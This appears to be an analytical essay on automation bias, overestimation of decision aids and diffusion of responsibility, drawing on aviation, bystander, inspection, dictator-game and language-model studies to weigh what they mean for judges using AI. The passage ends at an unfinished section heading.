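# How people overrate machines and feel less responsible for shared decisions, and what this means for judges who use AI

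## What changes when a person and a machine share a decision

A decision aid gives a person a recommendation, a score, a warning or a draft while the person keeps the final decision. Judges mainly encounter two kinds. A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. A language-model assistant uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to research, summarise, draft or recommend for a judge. Much of the early research on how decision aids affect their users came from aviation, where psychologists in the 1990s gave pilots automated advice that was sometimes wrong. They suspected that a person might credit the machine with better analysis than it delivers and might feel less answerable for the result, and that either could lead the person to look less closely at the evidence. Nominal review is human sign-off with little or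 no examination behind it.

A judge might have forty uncontested eviction applications to decide in a morning, with about four minutes for each. The law lets her grant an application if the tenant owes rent and received written notice in time. Software has processed every file and displays "legal requirements met" at the top of the screen. It also displays a warning when it detects something unusual. Below that line are sixty pages of letters, bank statements and postal receipts. She can read some of them first or sign without reading any.

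If she signs relying on the line, she shows automation bias, which means using a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996, according to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined it by the errors it produces. But the habit can occur without the errors. Most files on the list are probably in order, and on those a judge who signs without reading reaches the same result as one who reads, so their results differ only when the software fails.

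The software can fail to flag a problem. Suppose the file contains a letter from a care home showing that the tenant has dementia and a legal guardian, whom nobody has told about the case. The software has no test for this, so it gives no warning, and the judge does not notice. She has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The software can also give wrong advice. Suppose it has counted the landlord's proof of posting as proof of delivery, but the envelope, returned unopened, is on page 40. A judge who signs now makes a commission error, which means following wrong advice from the aid although other available information contradicts it. Skitka uses nearly the same definitions in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and counts as commission errors both the cases where people never check the advice and those where they follow it despite what the check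 shows.

A judge who fails to look for evidence against an AI's advice and a judge who sees such evidence but follows the advice anyway make the same error for different reasons. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They consider the weak form a kind of negligence and the strong form deference, which means treating the AI's judgment as more authoritative than one's own. They illustrate deference with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned a correct evaluation and adopted wrong advice. These are cases of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice when one would have decided correctly alone.

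Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the contradicting evidence was within reach, meaning that someone in the judge's role could find and recognise it with reasonable effort. If an unreasonable workload puts the evidence out of reach, they would not call the error automation bias. If the judge with four minutes has sixty pages that take twenty minutes to read, whoever drew up the morning's list has in effect decided that she will not read them, and it would be odd to attribute the error to her psychology.

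### Three causes of the same signature

A judge who has time to read a document may still sign it unread. The usual explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), whose review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gives three reasons. People take the path of least mental effort, and they believe the aid's analysis is better than their own. They also feel less responsible, so they put in less work when a machine performs the same function, as they might with a human partner. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a guide for healthcare staff, describes this last effect as a mental handover of both the task and the responsibility for it to the machine.

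The three causes were proposed before the review. Dzindolet and colleagues trace them all to Mosier and Skitka's 1996 paper, which offered them as hypotheses about why people use automation badly.

A judge can rely on a machine to save effort without holding any particular belief about machines. A line that reads "legal requirements met" is a shortcut whether it comes from a machine or a clerk, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to lean on human advice in the same way. A heavy workload plausibly makes the shortcut more tempting. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency, meaning slack monitoring of an automated process, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. But a lighter caseload might not be enough either, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and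 colleagues cite, found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace.

Crediting the aid with superior analysis is a belief, and it may be true. Software may well be better than a tired judge at counting the days in a notice period. Overestimation is the narrower fault of believing the aid more reliable or capable than it is on the task at hand. Dzindolet and colleagues add that people compare an aid with themselves before relying on it, so their reliance depends on the gap they perceive between the two. On their account, a judge who doubts her own grasp of housing law could trust a mediocre system, and a judge who overrates hers could fail to trust an excellent one.

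Overestimating the machine and saving effort may matter in different circumstances. In Skitka's earlier work, as Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, belief in the computer's superior judgment strongly predicted whether people followed advice that contradicted facts they could easily see. Skitka and her co-authors argued that attention and effort mattered far more than any belief about the machine when people had to find the contradicting information themselves. If that is right, overestimation would do most harm when the contradicting evidence is already in front of the judge, and laziness or fatigue would do most harm when the judge has to search a long file for it.

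### Bystanders, loafers and machines

The idea that people feel less responsible when others are present comes from experiments without machines. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) seated New York University students in separate rooms, with headphones and a microphone, for what they presented as a discussion of college life. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help and choked. The experimenters had led each student to believe that she alone could hear him, or that one or four other people could hear him too. They timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure.

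When students thought they were alone with the victim, 85% reported the seizure before his voice cut out. That fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were. All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but chance would rarely produce differences that large.

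Darley and Latané explained the result mainly by diffusion of responsibility, which means feeling less responsible for a task or outcome because another party shares it. They also gave two related explanations that people often leave out when describing the study. Each person takes less of the blame for doing nothing when many others also did nothing, and each listener can assume that somebody else has already gone for help. This last explanation seems to fit a judge using AI best, because she can see that the software has already been through the file. If she skips the check for that reason, she may feel as responsible for the order as before but think the work has already been done.

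The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measured how quickly the students responded, not how responsible they felt during the seizure. When asked afterwards, they said they had known about the other listeners but that this had not affected their behaviour. The students who stayed put were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. The best-known demonstration of diffusion of responsibility therefore relies on inferring a feeling from behaviour, and the students did not recognise that the other listeners had influenced them.

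Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Harkins and Petty (1982) in which people thought up uses for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. When the object was a knife, group members came up with fewer ideas than people working alone. When it was a detached doorknob, which is harder, they did not. According to a theory by the psychologist James Shepperd, people work less if the group seems able to succeed without them, if success seems unlikely to bring any reward, or if the reward is not worth the effort.

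Dzindolet and colleagues applied this theory to machines, which linked two of the causes. The better an aid seems, the more dispensable its user feels and the less she does. Overestimation would then be one cause of loafing, and if an experiment found that people made less effort when working with a machine they trusted, it would be hard to tell whether the result showed overestimation or loafing.

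The same authors note a weakness in the comparison with human groups. People tend to loaf when nobody can identify or evaluate their contributions, but one person's contribution is usually easy to identify and evaluate when the only partner is a machine. A judge's name is on the order. However, the order records only her decision, not how long she spent on each page, so her effort may be as hard to see as that of one member of a large group. Software also differs from a fellow bystander because it cannot go for help or feel ashamed of failing to act. Only experiments with machines can settle whether people still behave as though software shared the work or the responsibility.

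### Four claims in one story

These ideas combine into a story that runs smoothly from the line on the screen to a wrongful eviction. The story contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- (a) People overestimate decision aids.
- (b) People feel less responsible when they decide with one.
- (c) Overestimation and a weaker sense of responsibility each reduce scrutiny, which is the person's own examination of the evidence: what she looks at, for how long, and what she catches.
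- (d) Reduced scrutiny makes decisions worse.

Proof of one is not proof of the next, as an experiment in Skitka's NASA report shows. She had 80 undergraduates complete eight short simulated flights. They followed a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Some worked unaided, and the others had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students knew that the monitor could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

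On average, these students estimated the monitor's reliability in announcing events at about 81%, when the true figure was 94%. They gave their estimates at the end, after seeing it fail, and may have started with a higher opinion. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among the unaided students, and obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. So their scrutiny fell even though their estimates of the monitor were too low. They also reported trying just as hard as the unaided students.

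Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. Whether the monitor improved decisions overall depended on how often it failed. On the 88 events where it worked, the aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided, or 0.13 per event. On the 12 where it failed, they gave about 6 fewer, or 0.52 per event. If *f* is the share of events on which the monitor fails, gain and loss cancel out when 0.13 × (1 − *f*) = 0.52 × *f*, which puts *f* at one in five. The monitor therefore helped at a failure rate of 12%, but would have done harm at 30%, assuming that the students did not grow warier as the failures mounted. Courts must also consider that some errors are more serious than others, since wrongly evicting a tenant with dementia may outweigh many correctly counted notice periods.

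Similarly, in the bystander experiment, a victim heard by five people would have been about as likely to get help by the end of the seizure as a victim heard by one, although each of the five was much less likely to act. If each of *n* listeners goes for help with probability *P*, the chance that at least one of them goes is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, a formula that Darley and Latané give. For five listeners who each act with probability 0.31, that chance is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 0.84, compared with 0.85 for a single listener who believes she is alone. Help would have come later from the group, since at 45 seconds about half of the lone listeners had acted and none of those in the largest group had.

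That calculation assumes that the listeners act independently, as the students did, because none of them could learn what the others were doing. But the judge reads the software's assessment before she opens the file. If she signs everything marked "legal requirements met", her review catches no errors that the software missed.

### Feeling responsible, taking the blame, being liable

The claim that people feel less responsible is also ambiguous, because responsibility can mean three things. Felt responsibility is how responsible the decision-maker feels. Attributed responsibility is how responsible observers consider her to be. Legal liability is what a court or a disciplinary body can make her answer for. Any of these can change without the others. The evicted tenant may blame the judge entirely while the judge feels that the software made the decision. In many countries, the law lets an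 appeal court quash the judge's order but protects her from a claim for damages.

Concern about blame can lead people to use an aid they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk scores such as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. They were not overrating the scores, and arguably they did not feel less responsible either, since people who seek protection from blame know that somebody may hold them to account. A person who overrides the aid, meaning she departs from its recommendation, loses that protection. Jovchevski and colleagues also report that American physicians who want to prescribe outside the recommendations of a system called NarxCare risk a reputation as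 overprescribers and, at worst, the loss of their licence.

Feeling responsible for a decision and having to account for it publicly may affect each other. The engineer Cummings, writing mainly about military systems, warns that accountability could erode if computers weaken their users' sense of moral agency and responsibility. The danger grows, Cummings adds, when users see the interface as a legitimate authority. Cummings leaves open whether computers do weaken that sense of agency and responsibility.

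In the 1998 cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The experimenters also tried to impose accountability from outside, but this had no significant effect on performance. Perhaps the pilots who felt accountable were already more careful. In that case, telling a judge that she remains responsible for every order might settle who answers for the eviction without making her more likely to turn to page 40.

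## Do people credit machines with more ability than they have?

Overestimation can be measured by subtracting a decision aid's actual reliability from the reliability its user perceives. If a judge believes that her eviction software gets 99 files in 100 right and it actually gets 90 right, she overestimates it by nine percentage points. If she believes it gets 80 right, she underestimates it by ten. Both numbers are needed to show that people overestimate machines, but much of the evidence shows only that people follow them.

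Following a machine can be sensible even when it leads to errors. Suppose that the judge, working alone, would decide 80% of a certain kind of case correctly and that the software gets 90% right. Suppose also that each case has only two possible outcomes and that the two make their mistakes independently. The software will be right and the judge wrong in 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of cases, and the reverse will happen in 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If she knows nothing else about a case on which they disagree, she should follow the software, and she will then follow wrong advice in 8 of every 26 disagreements, or 31%. Each of these errors is over-reliance, because she would have decided the case correctly alone, even though she may have estimated the software's reliability exactly. She can do better only by finding evidence of which of them is right in a particular case, such as the unopened envelope on page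 40.

### Students who obeyed a monitor they underrated

The joystick task in Skitka's flight simulation took most of a student's attention. Meanwhile a square moved across a map, and each time it touched a coloured triangle the student had to press a matching button. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to respond before it returned to normal. All the students who had the automated monitor remembered afterwards that the gauges and map were accurate. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

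The aided students missed far more of the unannounced events than the unaided students did, and they also followed most of the monitor's false instructions. Only one aided student followed none of the six false instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The unaided students faced the same events on the same gauges while working the same joystick. If boredom, overload or trouble reading the dials had caused the aided students to miss events, the unaided students should have missed them too. The scoring was also lenient, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. So the monitor's presence caused the extra misses. No such comparison exists for the false instructions, because the unaided students had no monitor to give them instructions.

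On average, the students underestimated the monitor by about 12 points, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions.

A student who pressed only the buttons that the monitor recommended would have got 88 of the 100 events right, about four more than the unaided students did. The aided students' own checking added less than one event to that. A student who matched the aided group on the 88 events where the monitor worked, and the unaided group on the 12 where it failed, would have got about 95 right. The aided students got about six fewer because they did not read instruments that they knew to be accurate.

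Overestimation might still explain why some students made more errors than others. Those who believed more strongly that the monitor made them accurate missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and obeyed more false instructions (0.59). But the monitor did make students more accurate overall, so the belief was partly true. Skitka's report is inconsistent about perceived reliability. According to the text, the students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the accompanying table show the opposite. Even if the table is right, it is weak evidence that overestimation caused errors, because students estimated the monitor's reliability at the end, and those who had caught more of its failures would naturally estimate more failures.

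### Pilots who knew better

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that a real engine fire shows up on five indicators besides the warning system's message. When the system later gave a false fire warning, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

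Afterwards the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their stated view was correct, but they had just acted against it. The shutdowns could be defended on the grounds that shutting down an engine on a false alarm usually does less harm than ignoring a real fire, though the pilots themselves judged otherwise. The trials also had no comparison group that flew without the warning system. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that made a similar comparison, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

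These pilots' answers to a questionnaire about the warning message would not have shown that they trusted it too much. It is therefore hard to blame their actions on an inflated belief about the machine, at least one they could report.

### Looking without taking in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether the people who follow wrong advice are those who never check it, by recording what people looked at. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked unaided, and 42 had an aid that displayed a diagnosis, which they could verify by clicking on readings such as tank levels and valve flows. Each reading stayed hidden until clicked and then appeared for ten seconds.

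The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it identified the same fault correctly. This shows that the fault was well within the students' ability. Skitka's experiment did not allow this comparison for false instructions.

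Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading, as you would expect if they had noticed something odd, while those who missed it moved through the readings at their normal pace. This suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call looking but not seeing.

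In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the information they needed to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The nitrogen flow had been far below normal, but three of those four remembered it as normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings.

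The numbers are tiny, and memory is unreliable. A student who has just accepted a diagnosis may infer what the flow must have been and mistake the inference for a memory. The click times in the first experiment don't depend on memory, though, and they support the same conclusion.

These students do not seem to have thought the aid was infallible, because they kept checking it. But the check had always come out the same way, and they did it without paying attention. A judge could likewise open the file, scroll past the returned envelope on page 40, and sincerely report that she had read everything.

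### When people trust machines too little

Other researchers have found that people can also trust machines too little. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, distinguish two strands of earlier work. Algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), means trusting a computer less than its record justifies. Algorithm appreciation, from Logg and colleagues (2019), means giving a computer's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. A difference between the studies helps reconcile these findings. Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when its mistakes were smaller than a human forecaster's, while Logg's participants received advice without seeing how accurate it was.

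Manzey and colleagues tracked how a visible error changed students' trust in a diagnostic aid, which the students rated on a ten-point scale. Ratings rose while the aid worked and fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis. Students who saw it fail at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their original level of trust. One failure in a long run of successes should not lower trust this much if trust is only an estimate of reliability.

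The overreaction was still useful. When the aid failed at the end of the session, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Over the few hours of the experiment, students who had seen one early failure also kept checking almost everything, even as their trust recovered.

The type of task matters too, although much of the research on this measures perceived usefulness, fairness or trust rather than perceived accuracy. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) cites a survey of 958 Dutch people who rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. It also cites an experiment in which participants thought a human judge's procedure was fairer than a robot's in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing.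 In another, participants imagined filing for divorce and trusted a human judge more than an algorithm, especially when the partner had mental health problems. People seem to welcome machines when they want objectivity and resist them when they want someone who understands feelings. But a person who doesn't want an algorithm to decide her divorce may still think it highly accurate.

Expertise can raise or lower trust in a machine, depending on what the expert knows. Logg found that people who made forecasts for a living gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, cites evidence that frequent users of AI trust it more, while people with deeper technical knowledge may be more cautious. Most judges are experts in law but not in software, so they might give a machine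 too little weight on legal questions it handles well and too much on technical questions it handles badly.

### Would a juror rather follow a judge or an AI?

Watamura and colleagues tested the choice directly. In Japan, lay judges sit alongside professional ones and decide both guilt and sentence. In two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, the researchers asked people to act as jurors in a murder case. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband. Some participants read that he had regularly beaten her, and others read that she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

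Each participant also read that an experienced judge and an AI trained on a lot of case law disagreed about the sentence. For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. The recommendations were swapped for the other half. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). The researchers expected people to side with the judge in the cases that called for sympathy.

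In the first experiment, the average was 3.43 for the beaten wife and 5.20 for the impatient one. In the second, it was 3.64 for the mercy killing and 5.98 for the other. It made no significant difference which recommendation came from the judge and which from the AI, and Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to both.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Suppose the judge's recommendation moves jurors *j* points towards the sentence he recommends, and the AI's moves them *a* points towards the other. Jurors whose judge recommends prison move *j* − *a* points towards prison, and jurors whose AI recommends prison move *a* − *j*. The two groups differ by 2(*j* − *a*), which is zero whenever *j* equals *a*, whether both recommendations moved jurors by three points or jurors ignored both. To tell these cases apart, the experiment would have needed groups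 that heard from only one adviser.

Another reason to doubt the results is that more than half the participants in each experiment failed the attention checks, answering at least one of three simple questions about the case wrongly. This left 787 and 860 participants for the main analysis. The experiments still provide evidence against a strong preference for either adviser among ordinary people. They cannot show that anyone overestimates AI, because a sentencing decision has no correct answer to compare it with.

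### Language models and the sound of confidence

Questions with known answers allow a direct test. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with how often the answers were right. Its measure, expected calibration error, works by sorting answers into groups according to how confident people were in them. For each group one takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

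ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers of which 60% are correct, the gap for that group is 30 points. A high value could mean too much confidence or too little, because the measure doesn't include the direction of the gap.

The models' confidence in their answers matched their accuracy much better than people's confidence in those answers did. On multiple-choice questions, people erred mainly by giving high confidence ratings to answers that were right far less often than the ratings implied. Both confidence and accuracy were measured, so this is overestimation in the strict sense, and it is better evidence that people credit machines with too much ability than anything in the cockpit studies.

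People may misjudge chatbot answers because false ones read much like true ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 for perceived accuracy, and incorrect ones 3.62. Participants could only just tell them apart, as the gap was less than a fifth of the usual spread in the ratings.

Confident wording probably makes matters worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. Their confidence also varied less with difficulty than their accuracy did, so users who trust it will tend to be misled most on hard questions. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became much more confident when they saw a model's answers together with its stated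 confidence. The title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) indicates that the problem extends beyond English. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can also raise trust when they hardly support the claim, although access to sources may help people spot wrong answers.

Style alone may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several types of explanation and found no evidence that the type used substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. So for a judge reading a draft, the warning sign would be an unqualified statement on a difficult point, whether or not the prose is elegant.

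### What people learn from a model's record

People should learn from experience when to rely on a model, if they notice its mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested whether they do. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to argue as persuasively as possible for a given answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They told the students that "the advisor" might not always be correct, but not that it was a language model.

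In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. When the model that had always been right then argued for a false answer, 96% of the students accepted it.

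That last figure looks like blind faith, but I would not count it as overestimation without more evidence.

These students were doing no better than chance and had just seen the adviser get four out of four answers right, so following it was the better choice. The 61% is harder to defend. When a question has two options and the adviser has been wrong four times in a row, its advice is, if anything, a reason to pick the other answer. Asked how often the adviser had been incorrect, the students gave it 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Like the pilots with the false fire warning, they judged the machine reasonably but didn't act on that judgment.

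Those students learned the right answer each time. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people who got such feedback followed consistently helpful models 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, people followed the helpful models 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. Reliance also tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors.

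It is unclear how much of this comes from trust in machines. In the fourth experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. But in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers gave comments labelled as human an average trust rating of 3.69 and comments labelled as AI 2.88. People may distrust AI in general and still find its arguments convincing, particularly when a model is instructed to persuade them. A judge with a low opinion of AI could therefore still be persuaded by a well-argued AI draft.

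Lowering trust does not necessarily help either. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk reduced trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. But if people's trust in right and wrong answers falls by the same amount, they are no better at telling them apart. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed a model's claims beside the evidence for them. Its 26 users said they trusted the model less, but the researchers detected no change in how much users relied on it, though they could have missed a modest change with so few people.

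### When errors become rare

More accurate software makes overestimation less likely and harder to detect. Suppose the eviction software fails in one file in 200. A judge who handles forty files a morning will meet one failure every five mornings on average. If reading a file takes twenty minutes, she must read for about 67 hours to find that failure, assuming she notices it. Most of the time she is right to trust the software and right that checking turns up nothing. The students who looked but didn't notice the error had seen only 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment before the wrong one.

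She also can't easily find out that the rate is one in 200. If she checked *n* randomly chosen files and found no errors, she could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3/*n*. To show that it was below one in 200, she would have to check about 600 files without finding an error, which would take her 200 hours. Jones's students learned to distrust a bad adviser from feedback that came within minutes, but a judge may learn of a mistake only months later on appeal, or never if the tenant does not appeal.

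A judge can be right about how reliable software is overall and still greatly overestimate its reliability on a particular file. Suppose the software fails on every file in which the tenant has a legal guardian, which is one file in 200, and makes no other mistakes. A judge who believes it is 99.5% reliable is right about the morning's list as a whole. But on the file of the tenant with dementia, who has a guardian, she overestimates its reliability by 99.5 percentage points, and nothing on the screen distinguishes that file from the rest.

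## Do people feel less responsible, and check less, beside a machine?

A judge might know exactly how often her eviction software fails and still read her files less carefully than she would without it, because she feels that the software has taken on part of the job and the responsibility. To test this explanation, researchers have to measure at least how responsible people feel and how carefully they check, in people working beside a machine and in people doing the same work alone. Most experiments measure either responsibility or checking, but not both.

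### Boards that a robot had already inspected

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, measured both how responsible people felt and how much they checked. They asked 44 students to search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The program blurred each picture except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long it took. Half the students worked alone. The other half received boards that a robot arm called Panda appeared to have inspected first, with red marks around the defects. These students had to find anything the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks.

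Everyone saw the same 320 boards in four blocks, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the fourth. The researchers excluded two students, leaving 22 who worked alone and 20 who followed the robot. Of the five defects the robot missed, those working alone found an average of 4.2, and those following the robot found 3.3.

The students with the robot appeared to work as hard as the other group. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds a board to about 11. The groups did not differ significantly in area searched, search time, reported effort or how responsible they said they had felt for the task. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered, like Manzey's students who opened the right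 readings without taking them in.

Taken at face value, this result counts against the claim that feeling less responsible makes people check less. The students who followed the robot caught fewer defects but felt no less responsible, so something else must have made them less attentive.

But the experiment is too weak to rule out that people felt less responsible. It measured felt responsibility with a single question, which students answered after about 90 minutes of work, and few people like to say that they did not feel responsible for their task. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The statistical tests of area and time also left out the fourth block, where the robot's misses occurred. Even the evidence for a difference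 in defects found is weaker than it looks. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

A shortage of new defects could also explain the result, even if sharing the work had no effect. By the start of the fourth block, the average student working alone had found nearly 60 defects, while a student following the robot had searched 240 boards without finding a defect that the robot had not already marked. People who look for something that never turns up probably become less alert, and this might have happened just as easily without a robot if the boards had very few defects. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a third group that worked alone on such boards. The same ambiguity applies to the judge's list. If she stops noticing problems in files marked "legal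 requirements met", it may be because she feels that the software shares her duty, or because she found no problems in the last two hundred.

Experiments with human partners suggest that sharing a task can reduce effort more visibly. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, she checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who checked alone. The evidence on robots is less clear. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. Those with the robot tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags as everyone else. The students with the circuit boards, by contrast, said they tried just as hard but performed worse.

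### Splitting money with a computer

Economists study selfishness and guilt with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, decides how to divide money with another, the recipient, who has to accept the split. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) gave the dictator only two options. The fair option paid each player €10, and the selfish option paid the dictator €12 and the recipient €2.

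Some dictators decided alone, while others shared the decision with a second dictator, either a person or a computer. When the decision was shared, the selfish option went ahead only if both chose it. The computer chose selfishly as often as a human dictator had in an earlier session, and the players knew this, so they had no reason to expect it to be more or less selfish than a person. An eviction would work similarly if it needed both the software's clearance and the judge's signature, since either could stop it.

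After choosing, but before learning the outcome, the dictators rated how responsible they felt for the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person felt about 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those who shared it with a person, a difference well within the margin of error.

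Kirchkamp and Strobel summarise this as no treatment effect on perceived responsibility, meaning that it made no difference whether the partner was a person or a machine. But the same figures imply that dictators with a computer felt about 16 points less responsible than dictators who decided alone (14.05 + 2.35 = 16.4). This is the relevant comparison for a judge who used to decide alone, and it is the best evidence here that sharing a decision with a machine makes people feel less responsible for it.

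People may be partly right to feel less responsible when they share a decision. A dictator who decides alone can ensure the selfish outcome by choosing it, but a dictator with a partner gets that outcome only if the partner agrees. But every dictator could still guarantee the fair outcome by choosing it, just as the judge can still refuse to sign.

The drop in responsibility had no clear effect on what people did. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner, less common with a computer and least common alone, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Guilt did not differ significantly either. The players had no evidence to examine, so the game cannot show whether people who feel less responsible also check less.

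### Two abstracts that disagree

The abstract of an earlier conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility, but the abstract of the journal article of the same title (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports none. New data probably do not explain the change, because all the sessions described in the 2018 paper took place in 2016.

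More likely, the two abstracts refer to different measures. In the 2018 paper, dictators rated their responsibility for three things: the outcome, the recipient's payment and the other dictator's payment. Dictators with a computer partner rated themselves 18.7 points more responsible for the other dictator's payment than those with a human partner did, a statistically significant difference. The type of partner made no significant difference to the other two ratings. If the 2017 abstract refers to responsibility for the other dictator's payment, the strong effect it reports counts against the idea that machines dilute responsibility more than people do.

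One possible reason for that gap is that when the computer took the second dictator's place, a person still received the second dictator's money but had no say in the decision. People may reasonably feel more responsible for someone who cannot protect her own interests. This is a guess, since the authors do not explain the change between versions, but if it is right, the two abstracts do not really contradict each other.

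### Software instead of a colleague, or instead of nobody

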